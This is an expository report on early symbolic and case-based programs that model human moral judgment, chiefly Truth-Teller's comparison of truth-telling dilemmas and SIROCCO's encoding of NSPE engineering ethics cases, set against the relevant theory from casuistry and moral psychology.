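# Symbolic and Case-Based Programs That Model Human Moral Decision Making

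## What the programs set out to model

A computational model of moral decision making is a computer program, or a detailed design for one, that takes a description of a moral problem and reaches a judgment by steps meant to resemble a person's. Five such models appeared in the United States between 1995 and 2018. Ashley and McLaren, at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote Truth-Teller, which compares dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren then wrote SIROCCO, which looks up the professional rules and past decisions that bear on a problem in engineering ethics. *MoralDM* (2008), by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, imitates the way people refuse certain trade-offs. In 2010, Wallach, Franklin and Allen proposed how LIDA, a general model of the mind, could handle moral choices. In 2018, Bretz and Sun used another general model, CLARION, to simulate people's answers to moral dilemmas.

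Much of the moral theory in these models came from philosophers and psychologists who were not thinking about computers. It is easier to start with the techniques, which came from artificial intelligence.

### Rules, cases and architectures

A doctor wonders whether to lie to a patient about his condition. The lie would lift the patient's spirits and might help him recover. Arras, in *Principles and Particularity* (1994), shows how quickly a rule can settle the question: lying to patients is wrong, Dr. Jones has lied to a patient, so Dr. Jones has done wrong.

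A symbolic program reasons over explicit statements and rules that people can read, rather than learned numerical weights like those in a neural network. Someone first has to encode the story, which means turning it into a formal description, usually in predicate calculus. This notation states facts as relations between named things: Jones is a physician, Smith is Jones's patient, Jones told Smith something false. The program matches the conditions of its rules against these facts and draws the conclusions that follow, and anyone can check the chain of reasoning afterwards.

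Arras points out that the syllogism leaves out a second principle, the duty to do the patient good, which Dr. Jones would plead in defence. If a programmer adds that duty as a rule, the program derives two conflicting conclusions and needs another rule to rank them. American medicine now ranks the patient's right to know above the doctor's wish to comfort, but Arras notes that this came only after a long ideological struggle and that doctors elsewhere still dispute it. A programmer who writes in that ranking is therefore encoding what one particular community has settled on.

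Case-based reasoning instead handles a new problem by finding similar solved problems and adapting their conclusions. The solved cases that a program can consult make up its case library. For Dr. Jones, the library might hold a physician who hid a fatal diagnosis from a patient who had asked for it (wrong) and a nurse who told a frightened child that the needle would hardly hurt (acceptable). The program compares Dr. Jones's case with both. If Smith has a will to write and a family to provide for, the hidden diagnosis is the closer match, and the program classifies the lie as wrong. This method doesn't require anyone to rank honesty against kindness in general, but someone has to decide what makes two cases similar, which can be just as hard. A case-based program is often also a symbolic program, since its cases can be stored as explicit statements.

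A cognitive architecture is a general model of the mind's fixed parts (perception, memory, attention, action choice), written as software or as a design for software. It isn't specific to ethics, and the same parts would be used to find a way through a building. Applied to Dr. Jones, it would represent the sight of Smith's anxious face, the memory of an earlier patient who broke down at bad news, and the competition for attention between the urge to reassure and the rule against lying. The part that chooses actions would then decide what to say. This approach is attractive because it explains moral judgment with the same mechanisms that have to account for everything else a person does. However, it requires many more assumptions, any of which could be responsible for the answer.

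### Casuistry and the priority of cases

Casuistry is moral reasoning that compares a new case with settled ones instead of deducing an answer from a general theory. Catholic and Talmudic scholars practised it for centuries, and it later acquired a reputation for excusing any conduct. Its modern revival began with a committee and is due mostly to Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Abuse of Casuistry* appeared in 1988.

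In the mid-1970s both men worked with a commission set up by the United States Congress to recommend rules for research on human subjects. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other laymen. Observers expected deadlock. Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, reports that the members nearly always came close to agreement as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. This was true even of details such as what consent research on five-year-olds requires. He adds that they disagreed about which principles justified the result, with the Catholics citing Catholic principles and the humanists citing humanist ones.

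The members were surer of their particular judgments than of the principles from which those judgments supposedly followed, so Toulmin concluded that their certainty could not come from the principles. He came to suspect that appealing to a principle mostly serves to reconcile a moral judgment with a person's other religious or philosophical commitments. Jonsen and Toulmin went on to argue that moral understanding rests on paradigm cases, plain examples of cruelty or kindness, truth-telling or lying, that even a small child recognises.

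This story is one participant's account of one committee. Gaffney, in *Principles, First or Last?* (1990), a review of the book, objected that Jonsen and Toulmin assume the commission's consensus was correct and give the reader no reason to share their confidence. Gaffney added that some of the most important moral questions, such as how to organise and pay for medical care, do not divide into sets of similar cases. The first objection matters much more for a program meant to give good advice than for one meant only to judge as people do, because the latter only has to reproduce the confidence people place in cases, whether or not it is justified.

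Evidence beyond the commission also supports the claim that people give priority to cases when they argue. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, observes that when an intuition about a case conflicts with an intuition about a principle, ethicists nearly always keep the intuition about the case. Paulo also discusses a wartime example of someone reasoning from cases without appealing to a principle. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapses at a family's door. The mother very reluctantly concludes that they must give him up, because discovery would mean death for them all. Her son Marius asks what she would want another family to do if he were the fugitive. She finds the thought of surrendering Marius repellent, sees no relevant difference between the two young men, and changes her mind about Jan.

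The comparison showed her that the two judgments were inconsistent. It did not show which one to drop, and she might have replied that a family in Oslo would have to give up Marius as well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) uses the example of whether a surrogate-motherhood contract is more like hiring a babysitter or more like paying for sex. It concedes that, despite casuistry's long history, there is little useful to say about how one ought to choose between competing analogies. It also describes an error that the philosopher Shelly Kagan called the additive fallacy. James Rachels had imagined two greedy cousins, one who drowns a boy in the bath and one who finds him drowning and watches without helping. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels inferred that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally. This doesn't follow, because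 a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large one in another, depending on what else is present.

A human casuist can judge whether cases are similar without defining similarity, but a program needs a definite measure of it to run. Any such measure takes a position on what makes cases similar, a question the philosophers left open. Casuistry therefore gave programmers a plan (store settled cases, retrieve the most similar one, and apply its verdict to the new case) but very little guidance on how to measure similarity, the central step.

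### Sacred values and the counting of consequences

The second body of theory came from psychology laboratories. Economists had long modelled a decision as choosing the option with the best expected outcome, but people often do not make moral decisions that way. Researchers describe the contrast with two terms from philosophy, which in these programs mean that a person chooses the option with the best total outcome (utilitarian) or rejects an option because it breaks a moral rule (deontological).

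Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) offered one explanation of the refusals, which is that people hold some values as absolute and will not trade them against other values, least of all money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, wrote of "sacred values", to which a moral community attaches infinite or transcendental significance. The two terms mean nearly the same thing, a value people refuse to trade off whatever the consequences, so this report uses "sacred value" for both. Baron and Spranca trace the refusal to rules about actions, such as "do no harm", that apply regardless of results, whereas Tetlock and colleagues trace it to membership in a moral community. In their account, someone who puts a price on a child or a friendship has already failed as a parent or a friend, even if they then turn down the offer.

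Sacred values can also make decisions easier. Sloman, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, remarks that they spare people the hardest part of a decision; someone who does not eat meat, for example, never has to consider the price of a steak. Lim and Baron questioned students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States in 1996 and found the same features of sacred values in all three countries, including absoluteness, a sense of obligation and anger at violations. The values that students protected varied by country, so a program that models sacred values has to specify whose values it represents.

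Two further effects, omission bias and quantity insensitivity, often accompany sacred values in experiments. Omission bias means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. Quantity insensitivity means giving little weight to how many are helped or harmed once a sacred value is at stake. Ritov and Baron used a problem in which a dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. Some people show omission bias by leaving the dam shut, saying that they do not want to cause the loss of even one species. The experimenter then asks for the largest loss downstream at which the person would still open the dam, and divides the answer by 20. Someone who would accept 10 lost species scores 0.5, and someone who would accept none scores zero. Low scores indicate quantity insensitivity.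 A separate question identified people as holding the sacred value if they called causing the extinction of fish species unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits", and these people had lower scores than the others.

This finding appears to depend on how the question is asked. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* (2007), Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates the dam problem and two others. Half of them named their own limit, as before, and those with more sacred values were again less sensitive to quantity (a correlation of −0.57). The other half answered a series of yes-or-no questions about whether they would open the dam if it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. In this group, students with more sacred values were more sensitive to quantity (0.38). Bartels and Medin suggest that the first format draws attention to whether one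 may do harm at all, while the second implies that some trade-off is appropriate. Someone who cares about fish might therefore refuse to consider a trade-off, yet be especially sensitive to the number of species killed once a trade-off is assumed.

Omission bias has a similar problem. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found that people with sacred values tended to prefer acting in environmental scenarios, apparently because they felt obliged to step in. Tetlock and colleagues also caution that people's choices may contradict the values they declare. A program that always links sacred values to inaction and indifference to numbers therefore captures how people respond to one style of questioning, which is still worth modelling but is narrower than a law of moral psychology.

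### Intuition first or reasoning first

These experiments reflect a disagreement about what kind of process a moral judgment is, which bears on whether a model should be built from explicit rules. *The psychology of moral reasoning* (Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2008) sets out the main positions. The older tradition, from Kant to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, holds that reasoning comes first. Jonathan Haidt holds that for most people a moral judgment is usually a sudden feeling of approval or distaste, and that conscious reasoning comes later, mainly to influence others. One piece of evidence for his view is "moral dumbfounding", in which people hold to a verdict even though they cannot defend it.

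Marc Hauser and John Mikhail agree that the judgment is fast and unconscious but attribute it to an inborn moral grammar, whose principles operate before any emotion. They point to the trolley problem. In one study, 90 percent of participants would allow a bystander to switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five, but only 10 percent would allow the bystander to push a man in front of it to save the five. Joshua Greene attributes this contrast to two processes. The thought of pushing someone sets off an automatic emotional aversion, whereas the switch case lets people calmly compare the number of lives lost. Bucciarelli and colleagues argue that emotion and moral evaluation run independently and in parallel, so either may come first, and that conscious reasoning can sometimes overrule intuition because it can hold intermediate conclusions in memory.

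If Haidt is right, a program that works through rules step by step resembles the way people justify a moral judgment more than the way they reach it. Hauser and Mikhail's view suits symbolic programs better, since a programmer could in theory write down the unconscious principles it proposes. As of 2008, however, Bucciarelli and colleagues could find only a few candidate rules for the moral grammar. Greene's account seems to call for an architecture with two mechanisms and some way of resolving conflicts between them. None of the three accounts had prevailed when MoralDM appeared, so its makers, like those of the other programs, had to rely on assumptions that might prove wrong.

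### Explaining, advising and deciding

The programs also differ in purpose, and a single program may have more than one. A program meant to explain human judgment should answer the case of Dr. Jones as people do, including their mistakes. If people show omission bias, the program should too. A program that advises Dr. Jones might present the considerations on each side and the most instructive earlier cases, and leave the verdict to the doctor. Reproducing the doctor's own biases would not help. A bedside machine that must answer Smith's question itself needs a decision every time, even in cases unlike any its designers foresaw. Giving no answer also has consequences for Smith.

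Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another, and the wording of the papers can make the tasks hard to tell apart. Dehghani and colleagues count a decision by MoralDM as correct when it matches the choice of most participants in an experiment, which suits a model of human judgment. In the same paper, they also write that a closer analogy is more likely to yield "the correct moral one", which sounds like a claim about ethics. Whether human judgments are the right target is a separate dispute. The table gives each program's main aim.

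| Year | Program | Authors | Aim | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Truth-Teller | Ashley and McLaren | Model how people compare dilemmas, as a step towards advising them | Two dilemmas about telling the truth, encoded by hand | A written comparison of the reasons in each |
| c. 2003 | SIROCCO | McLaren | Advise | An engineering ethics case, encoded as a series of events | Rules and earlier cases that may bear on it, without a verdict |
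| 2008 | MoralDM | Dehghani and colleagues | Explain human judgment | A dilemma in simplified English, turned into predicate calculus | The chosen option |
| 2010 | LIDA proposal | Wallach, Franklin and Allen | Explain human judgment and decide for a machine | What an agent perceives and remembers | An action (design only) |
| 2018 | CLARION model | Bretz and Sun | Explain human judgment | A moral dilemma, encoded for simulation | A simulated judgment to set beside people's answers |

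## How Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about telling the truth

In 1988 the ethicist Carson Strong proposed a step-by-step version of casuistry. A person facing a moral problem lists the principles and professional duties that bear on it, the available actions, and the ways problems of this type can differ. For each action, the person then finds a paradigm, a real or imagined case in which that action would be justified. Finally, the person asks which paradigm the problem most resembles. In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, McLaren and Ashley (1995) hoped eventually to build a program that followed this method. Truth-Teller covers only the comparison in that last step. For each pair of dilemmas, it prints a few paragraphs on what they have in common, how they differ, and which of the two people facing them has stronger reasons to tell the truth.

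### The legal ancestor

Ashley had already written HYPO, a program that compares lawsuits and argues both sides of a dispute over trade secrets. He described it in his dissertation, *Modelling Legal Argument* (1988). *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) explains how HYPO uses earlier cases to work out which facts matter, justify a conclusion and construct arguments in a field that lacks a strong causal theory.

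HYPO describes each lawsuit along a set of "dimensions", which are features of the facts that favour one side to varying degrees. One dimension is the number of outsiders the plaintiff had told about the secret, since telling many people weakens a company's claim that anyone stole it. Given a new dispute, HYPO arranges the earlier lawsuits in a "claim lattice", with those that share the most dimensions with the dispute closest to it. The program cites a close case that the plaintiff won, then replies for the defendant by pointing out differences or citing a close case that the defendant won. It also varies the facts to produce the hypothetical cases that give it its name.

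Courts publish opinions that state which facts counted and which side won, and a case-based program can use both. If a defendant won a lawsuit in which some features favoured each side, a later lawyer can argue that the defendant's features outweigh the plaintiff's in that combination. Nobody issues rulings like these for ethical dilemmas, such as whether a baseball coach must report a player who is slightly too old for the team. *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction* (Ashley and Keefer, 1996) describes case-based reasoning about dilemmas of this kind as less formalised and more controversial than legal argument.

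McLaren and Ashley therefore had to write the reasons into each dilemma themselves, as separate items. They arranged the reasons from specific to general and gave the program rules for judging whether a reason applies more strongly in one story than in another. The difference from law is a matter of degree, because legal programs also use such reasons. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) describes how CATO, a descendant of HYPO, connects the facts of a lawsuit to the more general reasons that make them relevant. Unlike Truth-Teller, CATO also had real verdicts to work with.

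### Encoding a dilemma

A person encodes each dilemma for Truth-Teller as a semantic network, a set of named items joined by labelled links. The network includes the person deciding whether to tell the truth (the truth teller), the person who would hear it (the truth receiver), and anyone else the decision affects. It also records how these people are related, what the truth teller could do, and the reasons for each action.

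In each dilemma, one possible action is to tell the truth and another is not to tell it, such as by lying or keeping quiet. A few dilemmas include a third option. For example, Rick knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, but he could also talk to his father first.

McLaren and Ashley work through two dilemmas. In the first, Victor, a young lawyer with his own business, has a client who needs a complex kind of transaction that Victor has never handled, and he must decide whether to tell the client about his inexperience. In the second, Terry, who coaches a Little League baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore this. The table shows how McLaren and Ashley encoded the two stories.

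| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Truth receiver | His client | The league authority |
| Others affected | None | Sammie, Sammie's teammates, players on other teams |
| Reasons to tell the truth | The client's right to information about the service; the client's right to know of Victor's inexperience; protecting the client from unknown future harm; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Setting children an example of honesty; fairness under the rules of the game |
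| Reasons to keep silent | Financial gain; professional status | Competitive advantage for the team; sparing Sammie distress |

The program uses two hierarchies to relate such different stories. The first groups about 80 relationships, including family ties, commercial dealings and acquaintance, under more abstract types such as relationships of high trust, minimal trust or authority. Once the encoder has entered Victor as the client's attorney, the program can infer that the client is entitled to expect a lot from him.

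The second hierarchy classifies reasons. McLaren and Ashley based it on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying* and grouped all reasons under four general ones: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Each reason also has a criticality, which is how serious the consequences are. A reason is altruistic if it serves someone other than the truth teller, and principled if an ethical principle supports it. For example, the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience is a principled reason because it rests on the principle that professionals should disclose their inexperience to people who depend on them.

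The person who encodes a dilemma does much of the moral thinking before the program starts. Goodwill, status and future harm are not mentioned in the story about Victor, and a different encoder might have left one of them out or added the client's chance of finding a better lawyer. McLaren later acknowledged in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) that ethical theories are hard to turn into programs without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. The 1995 paper on Victor and Terry does not state where the dilemmas came from or how many were in the collection, so it is hard to tell how wide a range of moral situations the encoding scheme had to handle.

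### From two networks to a printed comparison

The program first aligns the two cases by pairing their reasons, relationships and actions. Some reasons are identical, while others match only at a higher level of the hierarchy. Victor's two reasons about his client's right to know and Terry's reason about the rules of baseball all fall under fairness, so the program links them there. It also links Victor's money and status to the team's competitive advantage under producing benefit. Terry's wish to set children an example has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction.

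In the second phase, qualification, the program estimates how strong each reason is, first within each story. It labels the client's right to know of Victor's inexperience as principled and altruistic, with high expectations of trust and duty because a professional is advising a client. It rates criticality as average because the story mentions no grave consequences. Terry's reason about the rules of the game gets the same labels, except that trust and duty are average because a coach has no special relationship with the players on other teams.

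The program then compares the linked reasons. It treats reason X as stronger than reason Y if X has higher criticality, or if X ranks above Y on at least one of four qualifiers (trust, duty, altruism and principle) and below Y on none. Victor's fairness reason is stronger than Terry's by the second test, because it ranks higher on trust and duty and equally on the other two.

This rule avoids numerical weights. If two reasons are equally critical, but one involves more trust and the other is more altruistic, neither counts as stronger, because the program can't weigh trust against altruism. That seems sensible, given how little agreement there is about such trade-offs. Letting a reason with graver consequences win whatever the other qualifiers are is much less cautious. Read literally, the rule can even make each of two reasons stronger than the other, when one is more critical and the other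 ranks higher on trust. Presumably the four qualifiers are meant to matter only when criticality doesn't settle the question.

The program also compares whole actions. Both of Terry's reasons for telling the truth have a principle behind them, whereas Victor's hope of future goodwill does not, so the program labels honesty "fully principled" only in Terry's case.

Alignment and qualification produce more material than anyone would want to read. The third phase, marshaling, selects from it, and the selection depends on which of five types of comparison the program is dealing with:

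- The dilemmas are comparable because they share reasons both for telling the truth and for not telling it.
- The dilemmas are comparable because both have critical consequences.
- The dilemmas share reasons for one of the actions but not for the other.
- The dilemmas are not comparable because they share no reasons for the same action.
- The dilemmas are not comparable because the consequences are far more critical in one than in the other.

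Victor and Terry fit the first type because each has a reason for honesty based on fairness and a reason for silence based on producing benefit. For this type, the program lists the similarities first, then anything that supports arguing that one person has a better case for honesty than the other. The fairness reason appears in both lists because the two people share it at the general level, but qualification has shown that it is stronger for Victor.

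The last phase, interpretation, turns the selection into English. The program follows a path through an augmented transition network, which lays out the orders in which points may appear in a text. Each type of comparison has its own region of the network, and each step along the path produces roughly one sentence.

The text on Victor and Terry first describes their dilemmas as similar, listing the reasons they share and the form each reason takes in each story. It then gives arguments for each of them having the stronger basis for telling the truth. The one argument for Victor is that fairness weighs more heavily in his case because of the trust and duty between him and his client. The four arguments for Terry are that honesty would set an example to the children, that the competitive advantage from silence is probably small, that all of Terry's reasons for honesty are principled, and that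 all of them are altruistic, whereas Victor also has a selfish motive.

The last two of these arguments are odd because they seem to mix how admirable a person's motives are with how strongly the situation calls for honesty. Victor's hope of earning his client's goodwill may be selfish, but it is still a reason to tell the truth, and it doesn't weaken the client's right to know. If Victor stopped caring about goodwill, the program's case for his honesty would look stronger, even though he would have one fewer reason to be honest.

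The printed text also leaves out two of the encoded reasons. The possible future harm to Victor's client favours honesty in Victor's case, and Sammie's distress favours silence in Terry's. Both would have supported the argument that Victor has the stronger case for honesty, which looks weak with one point against four. McLaren and Ashley do not comment on the omission, which a reader could notice only with access to the networks.

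The same encoding of Victor produces a very different text when the second case changes. In the new case, Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer at large. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives and asks where the third, Josh's neighbour Judy, lives. The program opens with the consequences, which it calls "life critical" for Josh, and concludes that the dilemmas are difficult to compare. It gives Josh's reasons for not telling the truth (Judy's life and her family's grief), then lists Victor's reasons on both sides as far less critical. It does not argue about which of them has the better case for honesty. The possible harm to Victor's client appears this time because the program lists all of his reasons instead of selecting among them.

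This is what McLaren and Ashley mean by sensitivity to context, and it is an achievement for a program of this kind. Truth-Teller changes the kind of comparison it makes when the stakes differ, whereas a simple count of shared features would only have measured how similar Victor's dilemma is to Josh's.

### What the ethicists thought of it

Because the program gives no verdicts to mark right or wrong, McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade its texts as they would grade short answers by college undergraduates. They asked the ethicists to ignore clumsy wording unless it seriously affected the substance. The ethicists gave grades from 1 to 10 for reasonableness (from "wrong-headed" to sophisticated), completeness (from shallow to comprehensive) and context sensitivity (from very insensitive to perceptive).

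In the first experiment, the ethicists read 22 comparisons. Truth-Teller wrote 20 of them, on pairs of dilemmas that the researchers selected at random. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor wrote one each. The ethicists knew that the set contained texts by people and by a program, but not how many of each or which were which. In the second experiment, they graded five more of the program's comparisons as a set. Each compared Victor with someone else, such as Terry or Josh. The table gives the mean scores.

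| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human average combines two very different sets of scores. One writer's text was rated the best of all 22, with 9.0 for reasonableness and 8.8 on each of the other two scales. Judging from the average, the other writer's text scored roughly 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's texts scored higher on all three scales. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging. They described the program as "somewhat successful" and its comparisons as mostly reasonable, though not as good as people's.

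McLaren and Ashley concede that two texts are far too few to establish how well people do this task, and that they never had a person and the program compare the same pair of dilemmas. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the pairs. They considered a stricter design premature because they were still trying to find out what to improve. Some of the judges also had ties to the project. The five people McLaren and Ashley thank for taking part include Strong, whose procedure they hoped to implement, and Matthew Keefer, who published with Ashley the following year. The disguise may not have worked well either. Truth-Teller's prose is stiff and repetitive, and it numbers its points the same way in each text, so an ethicist who had read a dozen examples could probably guess which ones came from a machine. Such guesses could have raised or lowered the scores.

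The improvement in the second experiment is harder to interpret. The score for context sensitivity rose from the lowest of the three to the highest, and McLaren and Ashley suggest that seeing one dilemma compared with five others made it easier to appreciate what the program was doing. That is plausible, but the ethicists were also grading a set instead of single texts, and the researchers had chosen the dilemma that the set was built around. Any of these changes could account for a rise of less than one point.

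The written criticisms are more informative than the grades. Several ethicists objected that the program did not consider how changing the facts might change its comparison. A person might ask whether Victor's inexperience would matter if he had an expert colleague to consult, or whether Terry should act differently if Sammie were a year too old. Truth-Teller's predecessor, HYPO, could vary the facts of a lawsuit and was named for these hypotheticals. McLaren and Ashley replied that adding this ability to Truth-Teller would require a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and people, and considered borrowing the method from Ashley's legal work.

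The ethicists also tended to question the abstract matches. One asked why the program connected professional status with financial gain under "producing benefit", a heading broad enough to cover almost anything. McLaren and Ashley saw two possible explanations. The hierarchy might need a more specific level, such as selfish benefits from one's job. Or people might normally look for exact matches between reasons when they think about dilemmas, and so would not find the program's abstract matches interesting. The second possibility is more serious, because the stories of Victor and Terry have only abstract matches in common. Without them, the program would have to class the two stories as incomparable.

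### Comparing without deciding

A finding from the following year raises a related doubt about whether experienced people compare cases at all. Ashley and Keefer gave 12 dilemmas about disclosing information to 14 high school students and 6 graduate students in medical ethics. They expected the graduate students to reason like casuists, and chose dilemmas that could easily serve as analogies for one another. But the students, including the graduate students, made relatively few references from one case to another.

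The graduate students instead thought about the duties of a particular role. In one dilemma, Dr. Lewis has an elderly patient who needs a longer rest from her demanding family than the three days in hospital that Medicare, the American public insurance scheme, will pay for. He must decide whether to report a more serious condition than she has. One graduate student simply applied a rule that this would cheat everyone who pays for the system. Another began from the doctor's duty to provide adequate care and looked for alternatives to exaggerating, such as a hospital fund for free care, a temporary stay in a nursing home, or a different but correct diagnosis with longer coverage. This student thought Dr. Lewis should exaggerate only if all of these failed. Ashley and Keefer classified 68 percent of the graduate students' 63 responses as reasoning from role-specific duties, compared with 28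 percent of the high school students' 149 responses.

These results were preliminary. Ashley and Keefer had not yet checked whether two people would classify the answers in the same way, and the questionnaire asked what the person in the story should do, which doesn't particularly invite comparison. They also point out that reasoning from a role partly resembles Strong's procedure, since it involves recognising a situation as a familiar type. Still, the study is evidence against treating Truth-Teller as a model of how skilled people usually settle a dilemma. The graduate students were also inventive about alternatives and conditions, and the ethicists had found a similar ability lacking in the program. Truth-Teller can weigh a third option if the encoder has supplied one, but it cannot come up with one itself.

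Comparison could still be useful for teaching or advice. Ashley and Keefer suggest that practice in contrasting cases helps novices learn which details bear on a professional's duties. It helps here that Truth-Teller doesn't give a verdict, because a student who reads that one can argue either way about Victor and Terry still has to work out what each of them should do. However, the program has built-in assumptions about what makes a reason strong, including the questionable one about selfish motives, and a student might absorb them.

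The lack of a verdict also limits what the comparison can establish. Even if Victor had a stronger case for honesty than Terry, it could be that both should speak up or that neither has to. A comparison can lead to a decision only if one of the two cases is already settled. If everyone agreed that Terry must report Sammie's age, and Victor's case for honesty were at least as strong in every relevant respect, then Victor would have to tell his client. Truth-Teller's method of comparing reasons is well suited to this kind of argument, but its dilemmas come without agreed answers. And in the published example, Victor's case is stronger than Terry's in some respects and weaker in others, so even a settled answer for Terry would not determine what Victor should do.

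A casuist also needs to know which settled case to consult. With Truth-Teller, a person has to choose the two dilemmas to compare. McLaren worked on choosing cases automatically in SIROCCO, and moved to engineering, where a professional board had been publishing its decisions for decades.

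## How SIROCCO finds the rules and precedents that bear on an engineering case

In 1954 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, created a Board of Ethical Review to give expert opinions on how its code of ethics applies in particular circumstances. According to NSPE, the board has issued more than 650 opinions, which engineers can search by subject, keyword, year or provision of the code. Each opinion describes the facts of a case and answers specific questions about them, citing provisions of the code and often earlier opinions in support.

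McLaren and Ashley built SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes) on these opinions. They described the program while still working on it, in a paper for *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development* (1999), a conference volume edited by Althoff, Bergmann and Branting. By then the program's library held 64 of the board's cases, on matters including gifts, political contributions, plagiarism, criticism of other engineers, and turning down a job after accepting it.

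One of these, Case 92-6, concerns drums on a client's property. Technician A, who works for an environmental consulting firm, takes samples from the drums and suspects from experience that they contain hazardous waste. If they do, the law requires certain steps, including notifying the authorities. The technician's supervisor, Engineer B, tells A to do no more than document the samples, because the client does other business with the firm. Engineer B then tells the client that the drums hold "questionable material" and suggests removing them. The client hires another firm to take them away.

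The code of ethics had 74 provisions when McLaren and Ashley wrote. One requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and others describe duties to clients. Most are very general, and they often conflict. The board decided that in these circumstances the duty to the public overrode the duty to the client, and that Engineer B should have been more forthright and reported the possible hazard to the client or the authorities. An engineer with a similar problem would want to see both this decision and the provisions behind it, and SIROCCO's task is to find them from a description of the new facts.

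### Principles defined by their cases

An intensional definition gives the conditions that a thing must meet, such as defining an even number as a whole number divisible by 2. An extensional definition lists the things that a term covers, such as explaining "Nordic country" by naming Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. After studying hundreds of opinions, McLaren and Ashley concluded that no intensional definition of a principle such as holding public safety paramount could be precise enough to deduce answers from. They proposed that the board had been defining its principles extensionally, by tying each one to the facts of more and more cases.

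This makes the meaning of a principle depend on its history. A newly qualified engineer who reads that public safety is paramount learns very little about what to do with suspect drums. After reading Case 92-6, the same engineer knows that the provision can apply before anyone has confirmed a hazard, and that a vague hint to the client doesn't satisfy it. The comparison with Nordic countries is limited, though, because anyone with a complete list of those countries can check whether Estonia is on it, but a new case isn't on the list of decided cases, so someone has to say which old case it resembles. The theory therefore still needs a measure of similarity, just as casuistry does.

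McLaren and Ashley call the process of tying an abstract principle to specific facts "operationalization." They borrowed the term from Mostow's 1983 work on card games, where it meant turning general advice into something a machine could carry out. They catalogued the techniques the board uses to do this.

A "Code Instantiation" links a provision to the conduct in question, the other critical facts, and the order of events. In the drum case, it might link the duty to the public to three facts in sequence: a technician tells an engineer that samples may be hazardous, the engineer gives the client limited information, and in doing so the engineer omits the technician's suspicion. If a later case contains a similar sequence, the program may suggest the same provision.

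"Define Code Superiority" applies when two provisions conflict and the board decides which takes priority in the circumstances. The board used this technique in the drum case. Although the word "paramount" already puts public safety first, the board still had to decide whether an untested suspicion about some drums was serious enough for that priority to apply, which the wording of the code doesn't settle. The decision also leaves open how the duties to the public and the client compare in other circumstances, for example if the drums had held something merely unpleasant. A programmer who wrote in a general ranking of public over client would lose this dependence on circumstances.

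One drawback of defining principles by cases is that old decisions can go out of date. In its *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, NSPE warns that it keeps opinions from before 1980 only for historic purposes, and that changes in the code and the law may have made them invalid. SIROCCO's library included some of these, such as Cases 70-4 and 77-11. If the society rewrites a provision, the facts that the board tied to the old wording may no longer show what the provision means. A person can take an opinion's date into account, but SIROCCO's formula for its initial search does not include it.

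### Entering a case as a sequence of facts

Truth-Teller needed someone to supply the moral reasons on each side of a dilemma. McLaren and Ashley came to regard this representation of cases as impoverished because it recorded the issues in a story more than what had happened and when. The order of events often affects a person's obligations. For example, Engineer B's vague message to the client is open to criticism because it came after the technician's warning. A day earlier, the same message might have been honest.

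They therefore designed the Ethics Transcription Language, in which a person enters a case as a numbered list of short facts. Each fact has a subject, then a "fact primitive" (a standard verb phrase such as "hires the services of" or "instructs"), then up to two further items. One of these items can be another fact, so a person can record that the technician told Engineer B that the samples might be hazardous. The language had 190 fact primitives, 70 types of actor and object (such as engineering manager, client firm and test samples), and 11 expressions for relating facts in time.

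The encoded version of the drum case has 14 facts. The table paraphrases the six at its centre.

| No. | Fact | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technician A collects samples from the client's site | While the firm is working for the client |
| 6 | Technician A believes the samples may be hazardous | After 5 |
| 9 | Technician A informs Engineer B of this belief | After 6 |
| 10 | Engineer B instructs Technician A to record that the samples exist | After 9 |
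| 11 | Engineer B gives the client limited information about the site (questioned) | After 10 |
| 12 | Engineer B does not inform the client of Technician A's belief (questioned) | As part of 11 |

The person entering the case marks the facts that raise the ethical question, here facts 11 and 12. If the case will go into the library, the person also records the board's conclusions and the provisions and earlier cases it cited.

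McLaren and Ashley had help with this work. They set up a website with a tutorial, a searchable vocabulary and 47 transcribed cases as examples, and at least six people around the United States used it to add 35 cases. A program checked the structure and syntax of each submission. McLaren and Ashley added terms that contributors needed but couldn't find in the vocabulary, and by 1999 it had more or less stopped growing. This is decent evidence that a few hundred terms can describe the kinds of events in these opinions, although it doesn't show that different people would describe the same event in the same way.

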